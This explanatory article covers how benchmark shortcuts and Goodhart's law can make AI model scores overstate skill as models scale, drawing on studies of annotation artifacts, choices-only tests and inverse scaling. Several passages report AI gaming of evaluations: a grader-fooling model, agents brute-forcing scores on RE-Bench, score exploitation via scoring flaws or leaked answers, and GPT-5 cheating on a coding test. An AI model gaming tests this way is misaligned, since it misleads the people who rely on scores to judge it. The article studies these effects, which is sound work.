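# Benchmark Shortcuts and Model Scale: When Higher Scores Do Not Mean More Skill

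## Benchmarks, shortcuts and Goodhart's law

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks for language models consist of questions with known answers, on subjects such as grammar, commonsense reasoning, science or computer code, and the score is usually the share of questions a model gets right. People care much more about the ability the benchmark's makers want to measure (the intended skill) than about the particular questions, and they hope that a high-scoring model will do about as well on similar tasks outside the test.

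A model can score well on a test without having learned the skill being tested. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia successfully in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The model had learned very little about pneumonia, but it could identify which hospital system a scan came from with near-perfect accuracy, for instance by a hospital-specific metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, knowing the hospital was enough for a reasonably good guess about the patient.

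### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. On the benchmarks discussed here, such a rule gives right answers without the intended skill. A model that has only memorised its training examples fails an ordinary test, which uses new examples of the same kind, but a model that relies on a shortcut passes.

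In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned position rather than shape. At least three rules fitted the original pictures: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels (the moons were smaller). A score on pictures of that kind cannot show which rule the network learned. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right basis for the answer, which is an expectation people bring to the task.

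Participants at a workshop on AI measurement at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI were asked how far they agreed with deliberately controversial statements. They showed almost no consensus on how to define reasoning in an AI system, or on whether such a property exists (Stanford HAI, *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*, 2026). In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) adds a caution about tests modelled on human exams. Some tasks that require intelligence in people, such as playing chess, turned out not to require it in machines, so a question's difficulty for people is weak evidence of what a model must be able to do to answer it.

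### How developers make and test language models

A language model is a neural network whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine its output. Developers first pretrain the model by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting the parameters so that it predicts each next word, or piece of a word, more accurately. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions with good responses written by people. Many add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a human or automatic judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

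At test time, the model receives a prompt, which is the text it responds to. In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes a few solved examples before the real question. These examples influence the answer but don't change the model's parameters.

Scale means the number of parameters in a model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. The three tend to grow together, and "larger model" often refers loosely to all of them. But an experiment can vary one and hold the others fixed, and then it matters which one changed.

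### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the following year, identifies the paper in a bibliography as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

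Most people know a later version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in 1997 in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper about audit in British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Strathern with popularizing it.

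Fodor applies the law to language models. The statistical regularity is that more skilled models tend to score higher, and the pressure is whatever developers do to raise the score. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways such a regularity can break, which can occur together. They call what someone wants the goal and what that person measures the proxy. On a benchmark, the goal is skill and the proxy is the score.

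Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation between the score and the skill. Whoever selects for a high score also selects for everything besides skill that raises it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Similarly, if a developer tests fifty versions of a model on a benchmark and keeps the top scorer, that version is probably better than average, but it probably also got lucky or benefited more than the others from the test's shortcuts.

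In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and goal holds over the ordinary range but changes at the extremes, where optimisation leads. Errors in an answer key can cause this. Fodor cites an analysis that found that 30% of a Google emotion dataset was mislabelled. A model that recognised emotions perfectly would score about 70% on such a test. Below that level, a rising score may track rising skill quite well, but a model can score higher only by reproducing some of the labellers' mistakes. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as the harder one to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

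Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy by means that do not improve the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains students in general test-taking, which raises their scores but probably weakens the correlation between one test and another. Fine-tuning a language model on practice questions from the benchmark itself is similar. Fodor reports a study in which fine-tuning on the training portions of question-answering and text-comprehension datasets doubled performance, but fine-tuning on some benchmarks lowered scores on others.

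The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law involves a second party with its own aims. Fodor describes a model that researchers built to return the same output to every instruction, formatted to mislead the software that graded it. The output misled even advanced graders such as GPT-4 about 80% of the time. The model had no skill, so its score clearly did not measure skill.

The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional case is not Goodhart's law, because the regularity between proxy and goal still holds among high scorers. That seems right as a reading of Goodhart's own sentence, which requires the regularity to collapse. For benchmarks, the size of the effect matters more than the label, and the regressional effect is the one we can measure with simple algebra.

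### The regressional case in numbers

Suppose that a model's score S is the sum of two parts,

S = V + U,

where V is the contribution of the model's skill and U the benefit it gets from shortcuts. Measure each from its average over the models under comparison, so that both have mean zero. (A shortcut that helps every model equally then drops out, as it should, since it changes no comparison.) Suppose further that V and U are independent and normally distributed. The expected value of V for a model with score s is then s multiplied by Cov(V, S)/Var(S), the slope of the regression line of skill on score. Independence makes Cov(V, S) equal to Var(V), and it makes Var(S) equal to Var(V) + Var(U). So

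E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(U)).

If Var(V) = 1 and Var(U) = 0.25, the factor is 0.8, and a model that scores two points above average is expected to be 1.6 points above average in skill. If Var(U) is 1 instead, the factor is 0.5, and half of the lead is expected to come from the shortcut. The factor is also the square of the correlation between score and skill. In the first example, a fifth of any lead is expected to come from the shortcut, even though the correlation is as high as 0.89.

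*Embedded Agency* suggests that this form of Goodhart's law is the easiest to overcome, by using Bayes' rule to discount the score by the known factor. But the discount depends on Var(U), which for a benchmark measures how much the models differ in their use of shortcuts, and a table of scores does not contain that information.

As long as the assumptions hold, expected skill keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. The assumption about distributions matters a good deal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how the correlation between measure and goal behaves among the very top scorers. With normal distributions, it shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the discrepancy between measure and goal has heavy tails, so that very large values are not so rare, and its tail is thicker than that of the goal, the correlation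 at the top can become negative, and further selection then does harm. They calculate that with such tails and an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top 49% can be counter-productive. A percentage score cannot have an unlimited tail, so the theorem does not apply directly to benchmarks. The nearest equivalent would be a flaw that a few models exploit to get most of the way to full marks.

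An experiment with language models shows that the goal can fall while the proxy rises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, in place of human judgement to supply the true score. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the imitations, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As optimisation continued, the true score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues derive the same regressional formula as above and point out that a purely regressional effect could not produce the decline. They attribute it mainly to the extremal variant, because optimisation had pushed the answers outside the range on which the imitations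 were trained.

For the question of scale, independence is the weakest assumption. If larger models are better at the task and also better at finding shortcuts, V and U rise together. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse this case. Write *a* for Var(V), *b* for Var(U) and *c* for the covariance of V and U; the factor becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With Var(V) = 1 it takes these values:

| Var(U) | Covariance of V and U | Skill per point of score |
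|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 (the maximum) | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | −0.3 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

When skill varies more than shortcut benefit, a positive covariance between them makes a lead in score a worse guide to the size of the lead in skill. When the two vary equally, covariance makes no difference, because each accounts for half of any lead in score. In the row with a negative covariance, more skilful models rely less on the shortcut. A one-point lead in score then corresponds to slightly more than one point of skill, so the benchmark understates the difference in skill between models.

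Suppose a small model scores 60%, with 10 of those points due to a shortcut, and a large model scores 80%. If the shortcut also adds 10 points to the large model's score, both scores overstate skill, but the 20-point gain is entirely skill. If it adds 20 points, skill has risen by only 10, and if it adds 5, skill has risen by 25. Inflated scores and inflated gains are therefore separate problems, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. A shortcut can add points only on questions that the model cannot already answer by skill, so its possible benefit shrinks as skill approaches full marks.

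### Poor measures and spoiled ones

A benchmark can mislead because it was a poor measure from the start or because pressure made a good one unreliable. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, distinguishes spurious statistical regularities from the ones Goodhart's law describes, which are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

Goodhart's law originated in monetary policy. In an account that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that central banks in the early 1970s each targeted the measure of the money supply that had so far had the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many such relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the chosen targets. Some of that may have been regressional, because the relation that has looked most stable so far will tend to be one that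 has been lucky. In the pneumonia test, by contrast, scans from the original hospitals carried the hospital's mark before anyone tried to get a high score on them, so the score was misleading even without pressure to raise it.

If a benchmark is contaminated, meaning its test questions have leaked into the training data, a new set of questions written in the same way will fix the measure. If the shortcut comes from how the questions were written, the new set will contain it too, so a different fix is needed.

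Training is one of at least three sources of pressure on a benchmark. Fodor notes that public benchmarks soon end up in the text developers use to train new models, and that a model can pick up statistical regularities typical of a benchmark's questions even if it has memorised none of the answers.

When developers choose between models, they try different designs, data and training settings and keep what scores well, so the final model can fit the benchmark closely even if no test question entered its training data. Fodor lists conference papers, citations and media attention as rewards for high scores. Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, writes that vendors of language models treat benchmarks as marketing, and that good results raise their valuations, which do not fall when academics question those results.

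The third source appears when the model is an agent, a system that takes actions such as running programs, and can work on its score during the test. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning assignments, both people and models could submit preliminary solutions and see their scores. People had little time to exploit this within the eight-hour limit, but Fodor reports that the models quickly tried many slightly different solutions and raised their scores by brute force. An agent may go further and engage in score exploitation, which means raising its score through a flaw in the scoring procedure or through leaked answers, without doing the task.

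### The worry as an argument

The suspicion that benchmark scores flatter larger models rests on four claims:

1. A shortcut gives the right answer to some of a benchmark's questions.
2. Models use the shortcut.
3. Larger models use it more than smaller ones do.
4. Developers train models to raise the score, or select models by it.

Therefore the gains in score that come with scale overstate the gains in skill.

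Premise 1 is hard to deny for many datasets. Geirhos and colleagues argue that making a dataset some orders of magnitude larger does not remove shortcuts, because systematic biases persist in big collections. But the presence of a shortcut does not show that models use it, so premise 2 needs separate evidence. The argument also assumes, without stating it, that the shortcut is right more often than the answers it replaces. Otherwise, using it would not raise the score. Whether this assumption holds depends on how many questions the shortcut gets right (agreeing items) and how many it gets wrong (conflicting items).

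If the first three premises are true and the shortcut does raise scores, then scores rise faster than skill even on a benchmark that nobody has ever tried to do well on. That conclusion doesn't need premise 4, which instead uses Goodhart's law to give a reason to expect the gap to widen over time, because training and selection favour whatever raises the score, including shortcuts. Selection can also inflate progress without any increase in scale. A developer who tries many models of one size and publishes the best will show an improvement, part of which is regressional. If the next model is also larger, this gain is easy to mistake for an effect of size.

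The conclusion about scale depends mostly on premise 3, which can fail even if premises 1 and 2 hold. Every model might use the shortcut, but larger models might use it no more than smaller ones. All the scores could then be too high even though the gains from scale were real. Reiter believes that models cheat more as they become larger and more sophisticated, and cites a coding test on which GPT-5 cheated most often. One model's result is weak evidence of a trend with size, because models from different generations also differ in many other ways.

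In a more controlled comparison, Gao and colleagues optimised two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy for the true score. The gap between proxy and true score was almost the same for both models, and the true score peaked after nearly the same amount of optimisation, although the researchers had thought the larger model might exploit the proxy's errors substantially faster. They tested only two sizes, and their proxy was a reward model rather than a benchmark, so the result is only one example of premise 3 failing when a proxy has errors and both models exploit them.

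## How a benchmark comes to reward a shortcut

How much a benchmark rewards a shortcut depends on its mix of agreeing items, which the shortcut gets right, and conflicting items, which it gets wrong. If q is the share of agreeing items, then

score = q · (accuracy on agreeing items) + (1 − q) · (accuracy on conflicting items).

In a benchmark with q = 0.85, the shortcut agrees with the correct answer on 85% of items and conflicts with it on the other 15%. A small model that doesn't use the shortcut gets 60% of both kinds right, so it scores 60%. A larger model gets 98% of the agreeing items right but only 20% of the conflicting ones, so it scores 0.85 × 98 + 0.15 × 20 = 86.3%.

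| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreeing items | 60% | 98% |
| Accuracy on conflicting items | 60% | 20% |
| Benchmark score | 60% | 86.3% |
| Balanced accuracy (both kinds weighted equally) | 60% | 59% |
| Shortcut reliance (agreeing minus conflicting) | 0 points | 78 points |

The larger model scores 26 points higher, although its balanced accuracy is one point lower. Anyone who saw only the scores would think it was far better at the task.

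A little algebra turns the formula into

score = balanced accuracy + (q − ½) · shortcut reliance.

For the larger model, this gives 59 + 0.35 × 78 = 86.3. The second term is the reward for using the shortcut. It is zero when q is one half, so a benchmark with equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting items does not reward the shortcut, however heavily a model relies on it.

Balanced accuracy is also an imperfect measure of skill. A model that follows the shortcut on every question has a balanced accuracy of 50%, even on a four-option test where random guessing gets 25%. Its benchmark score is q, the share of questions the shortcut gets right. With q = 0.85, following the shortcut everywhere would raise a model's benchmark score by 25 points if it could otherwise answer 60% of the questions correctly, and lower it by 5 points if it could answer 90%.

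### Where shortcuts come from

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, a task that researchers in the late 2010s treated as a test of language understanding. A system reads a sentence and a hypothesis (a second sentence) and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

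People who write many questions in a short time fall into habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers who needed a contradiction often used words such as "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Workers also often mentioned cats in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For a neutral hypothesis, they tended to add a reason or a purpose, and for an entailment they replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their example had a caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral hypothesis.

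Expert writers seem to leave fewer clues to the answer. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, models that read only the hypothesis got about 60% right on items by lay writers and did up to 14% worse on items by experts. But the models were trained only on lay writers' items, so they could not learn any habits specific to the experts.

In multiple-choice tests, the wrong options can differ from the right one in ways that let a model rule them out without solving the problem. HellaSwag tests commonsense by having a model pick the most sensible continuation of a situation. People wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so style alone may reveal the right answer, as *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) points out. Sometimes the layout is enough to reveal it. According to *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026),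 Gemma4-31B scored 100% on a five-option visual task with a fixed layout after the experimenters had removed all the images.

Sampling can also create a shortcut, as it did with the hospital scans. The benchmark MM-UPD tests whether a model notices that a question has no valid answer. In one part of it, the makers created unanswerable items by pairing questions with images from a different source, so a model could use the kind of picture to identify them. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that a simple classifier given only the images could tell which of two random items, one answerable and one not, was unanswerable 84% of the time, where chance is 50%.

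A benchmark can also reward a shortcut when some answers are correct much more often than others. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that "2" is the correct answer to over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, which tests models on the spatial layout of scenes in videos. In the questions on CV-Bench, another visual benchmark, that ask which of two objects is closer, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is correct in none of the 42 that include one.

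### From an available shortcut to a used one

A partial-input test withholds something that a skilled solver would need and measures how often a model is still right. In 2018, two teams did this for language inference by withholding the first sentence of each pair. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence, called the hypothesis, and it chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's test items. Always choosing the most common label would get 34%. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied texts, the classifier got about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

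Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural network on ten datasets, giving it only the hypothesis from each sentence pair. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six datasets and no better on the other four. On one of the six, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for systems given both sentences.

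These results support only premise 1 of the argument about scale, since a model that has both sentences may still answer by comparing them. To test whether models do this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into those their hypothesis-only classifier had got right (agreeing) and those it had got wrong (conflicting), and ran three leading systems on each group. The best, a network called DIIN, got 93.4% of SNLI's agreeing items right and 72.7% of its conflicting items. With q = 0.67, the formula gives an overall score of 86.6%, and DIIN's measured score was 86.5%.

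DIIN's balanced accuracy was 83%, so the surplus of agreeing items added only about 3.5 points to its score. The 21-point gap between agreeing and conflicting items may overstate its reliance on the shortcut, since the conflicting items could be harder for other reasons. On the main MultiNLI test set, the lowest-scoring of the three systems had a gap of 29.5 points, and DIIN, the highest-scoring, had one of 23.5. The systems are different designs, not different sizes of one model, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of scale, but in this comparison the better scores did not come from relying more on the shortcut.

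The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task was a much worse case. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two warrants, which are background assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 77% in its best run, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained and tested BERT on the warrants alone, and it still reached 71%.

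The strongest single cue Niven and Kao found was the word "not". When it appeared in only one of the two warrants, that warrant was correct 61% of the time across the whole dataset but only 52% of the time in the test set, so "not" cannot explain much of the 71% by itself. They also found other cues, including common words such as "is" and "do". BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did, which they took as a sign that a stronger learner can exploit subtler combinations of cues.

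Niven and Kao's decisive experiment changed q. For each test question, they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant the right one. Any cue in the warrants that gives the right answer to the original gives the wrong answer to the copy, so q is exactly one half for all such cues, including those nobody has identified. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its median to about 50%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension, which seems fair for a model fine-tuned on this task's 1,210 training examples.

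In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) first guessed that the shortcut was to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the first sentence. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this rule is right if the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" but wrong if it is "The actor was paid by the judge". They counted 2,158 examples in MultiNLI's training data that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it, so q = 0.89 among the examples to which it applies.

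They then built HANS, a test of this rule and two narrower versions of it, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Half of the pairs are agreeing items and half are conflicting. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right on the agreeing items but mostly scored below 10% on the conflicting ones, where guessing would get 50%. When the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT's accuracy was 0%. Crowd workers got 75% of the agreeing items and 77% of the conflicting ones right, so people found HANS fairly hard but did no worse where the rule fails.

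HANS exposed an extreme reliance on the shortcut, but that reliance probably did little for BERT's score on MultiNLI. The rule applies to 2,419 examples, about 0.6% of the training set. When McCoy and colleagues retrained the models with 30,000 extra HANS-like examples, most of them did very well on HANS. BERT's MultiNLI accuracy rose slightly when it lost the shortcut, from 84.1% to 84.4%, though two of the simpler models lost three and six points. A model can therefore rely on a shortcut almost completely without inflating its score much, if the shortcut applies to few of the benchmark's questions. The reliance becomes a problem when someone uses the model on text where the shortcut applies often.

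### Multiple-choice tests without the question

The systems in those experiments had trained on thousands of examples from the dataset they were tested on, so they could have learned its quirks. General-purpose language models are usually tested without such training, with at most a few solved examples in the prompt. In their 2024 experiments, Balepur and colleagues gave four openly available models the answer options, but not the questions, from three multiple-choice benchmarks, HellaSwag, ARC (school science) and MMLU (mostly college subjects). The prompts contained between 5 and 25 solved examples in the same form.

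In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the models significantly beat the score for always choosing the most common letter. LLaMA-2 70B had the largest lead, 33 points on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5% without seeing the text it was supposed to continue. Larger models tended to do better at this, though the four models came from different developers.

A follow-up, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), tested 12 newer models. When shown only the answer options, all of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning step by step before answering raised these choices-only scores in 15 of 36 combinations, and it raised them less than it raised scores on complete questions.

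Keeping the question but removing the options also lowers scores. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 models medical exam questions and found that mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they withheld the options. Some of that drop reflects a harder task rather than a lost shortcut, because the models have to recall a diagnosis instead of recognising it in a list.

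### Inference about the missing question

The main objection to choices-only tests is that a model may have inferred the question from the choices. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. It could also reason that the question is probably about recycling and that only the can is easy to recycle. A student who did that would show some of the knowledge the question tests. Poliak and colleagues had already encountered this problem in 2018. One of their datasets contained hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which anyone can judge true from the meaning of the words.

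One way to distinguish the two is to have the model write down the question it thinks it is answering. Balepur and colleagues did this with LLaMA-2 on ARC in 2024. In the 43 cases they examined where the model wrote an answerable question and picked the right option, its question had the same meaning as the original 42% of the time. When it picked a wrong option, its question never matched. The 2025 follow-up found that when models tried to infer the question on ARC, they matched it in 83% of their successes and 9% of their failures. Across 180 written reasoning traces, the models sometimes used shallow tricks, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, eliminated false options or guessed the question. The shallow tricks were associated with wrong answers.

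A match could also come from memory. Nananukul and Kejriwal treat the ability to reconstruct a question from its options as a sign of memorisation, though they acknowledge that a model could also infer the question. Their strongest models could reconstruct about one medical question in four, and answered those about as accurately as the rest. Balepur and colleagues had already tested for memorised answers in 2024 by showing models a question with four identical options, so that only a model that remembered the letter could answer. They found no strong evidence that models had memorised the answers.

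Changing an answer option tests how a model chose its answer more directly than reading its explanation does. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, explaining that the other objects belong in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is equally correct, and the model switched to the glass bottle. If it had inferred a question about heat-producing reactions, the stove should have been an easy choice. This is one example, but the method would work on any question for which someone can write a second correct answer.

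*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used the comparison of questions to audit 12 benchmarks. Three strong models answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and another model judges whether the guess matches the original. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models find the right answer while guessing the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items from the options, but only 6% met this stricter definition. On MMLU, 12% of items met it, and on HellaSwag, 31% did.

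Those figures can err in both directions. If a model picks the right answer by luck but guesses the question wrong, its answer counts as a shortcut, and on a four-option test this happens quite often. An answer also counts as legitimate inference when the model simply remembers the question from training. The judge agreed with human annotators only 82% of the time. Still, the correction for TruthfulQA is so large that raw choices-only accuracy is clearly a poor estimate of how many items have shortcuts.

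The audit also found that shortcuts had little effect on comparisons between models. Ten models averaged 77% both on the items with shortcuts and on the rest, and removing the flagged items left all ten in the same order. GPT-5's average fell from 87.8% to 87.7%. If shortcuts in the answer options were a major reason the best models lead, removing those items should have noticeably shrunk their lead.

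Repairing a benchmark can create new faults. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with additional wrong options written by language models. *BenchMarker* flagged 22% of MMLU-Pro items for having more than one right answer, compared with 10% for MMLU, and implausible wrong options also became more common. In one item with two right answers, the intended answer was "zero" and an added "wrong" option was "does not change", which meant the same thing. Part of the drop in scores from MMLU to MMLU-Pro comes from such errors.

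### Image benchmarks without the images

Inferring the answer is a weaker defence of a high score when the benchmark is meant to test vision. For example, a model may use medical knowledge to guess what a scan probably shows without reading the scan.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six image and video benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy, and typically described the missing pictures as if they could see them. That percentage doesn't account for guessing, which matters on a benchmark like VQA-RAD, where every answer is yes or no. On MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions with four options, GPT-5.1 scored 48% without images and 76% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. After subtracting from both scores the 25 points that random guessing would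 earn, the figure is 45%, which is still high for a test of vision.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams. Depending on the prompt's wording, some models refuse to answer when the picture is missing, which can hide the problem. The makers of VideoMME, a video benchmark, reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 15% without the video. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) changed the prompt slightly and measured 41.4%.

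Text-only success has at least two causes, general knowledge and regularities in the benchmark. To separate them, Brown and colleagues train a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, test it on the remaining fifth, and repeat this until every question has been tested. Any improvement over the same model without that training comes from the regularities. The training added 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench. It added nothing on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions there without the images. Text-only success on MMMU seems to come mostly from knowledge that models acquire in pretraining. Text-only scores also rose with the size of the language model on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench.

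Ordinary training can teach the same regularities. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions generated from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so little of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding depended on the video. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they tested, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

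A visual benchmark can be harder than this to answer without the visual material. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has 522 tasks about pictures and videos, and a model that wasn't shown them passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts. It passed 67 at least once, about the rate that luck would produce on questions with two possible answers.

Even when a text-only model does well on a benchmark, a model that has the images may not be answering from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left only conflicting items, on which the models' text-only guesses were wrong. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, 240 of 1,042 questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on those. These figures imply that its accuracy on the removed questions was 75%, a gap of 60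 points. With five options, 15.4% is below chance, which suggests that the text was leading the model to wrong answers, although questions that all three models got wrong may also be more likely to have errors in the answer key. On MMMU-Pro, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer half of the questions without the images, but with the images it got 68.2% of the remaining questions right, almost the same as its 68.0% on the full benchmark.

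## Tasks on which larger models did worse

If larger models rely more on a shortcut, the effect should be easiest to see on a test with only conflicting items (q = 0), where the shortcut always fails. Relying on the shortcut lowers the score on such a test, so a larger model can do worse than a smaller one.

Performance on some tasks gets worse as models get larger, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. In U-shaped scaling, performance falls with scale and then rises again in still larger models. In inverted-U scaling, it improves at first and then declines. These terms describe results from the models tested so far, so a task's category can change when a larger model is tested.

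### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse. Entrants had to submit at least 300 questions with answers, and plots of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. The organisers then tested the entries on other models, including unreleased ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win with questions that caused trouble only for GPT-3. McKenzie and colleagues measured scale by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 for these models.

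The organisers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, but no second prize ($20,000) or grand prize ($100,000). Many entries showed inverse scaling but did not show that the failure would matter much in real use.

A task can appear to show inverse scaling because its answer key is wrong. Swapping the labels on a set of simple true-or-false questions, for example, would make better models score lower. To rule this out, the organisers paid workers to answer at least 50 questions from each winning task. The workers agreed with the entrants' answers 98 to 100% of the time.

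### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues sort the winning tasks by what they think caused the decline. One proposed cause is a strong prior, in which memorised text overrides the prompt's instructions. In Memo Trap, the prompt asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to prefer "fonder".

A second cause is unwanted imitation of mistakes in the training text. In the Modus Tollens task, a model is told that John has a dog if he has a pet and that he has no dog, and it must say whether it follows that he has no pet. It does, but people often get this form of argument wrong, and a model that predicts human text well may learn the error. Small models in the contest scored near 100% and large ones near 0%. However, the right answer to every question in this set is "Yes", so a model that always says yes gets full marks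 without using logic. The small models' scores are therefore poor evidence that they had a skill the large ones lacked.

Some tasks contain a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the intended one and that a model may do instead. In Sig Figs, for example, a model must round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, choosing between 94000 and 93786.33. Some larger models consistently chose the number rounded to two decimal places.

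The remaining cause is a set of solved examples in the prompt that are correct but misleading, as in Hindsight Neglect, described below.

### How an easier task gets in the way

The NeQA task shows how a distractor could produce a decline. It consists of an existing set of multiple-choice questions with "not" inserted after "is", which makes the other option correct. One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon" as answers.

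The smallest models can't handle the question format, so they guess and get about half of the answers right. Larger models connect "beagle" with "dog" but miss the "not", so they choose "dog" and score below chance. In many of the model series, this happened beyond roughly 10^22 training operations. A still larger model may take the "not" into account and choose "pigeon", so its accuracy rises again.

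A simple formula describes all three stages. Suppose a model does the real task on a share t of the questions and the distractor task on a share d, and guesses between two options on the rest. The distractor always gives the wrong answer, so

accuracy = t + ½(1 − t − d) = ½ + ½(t − d).

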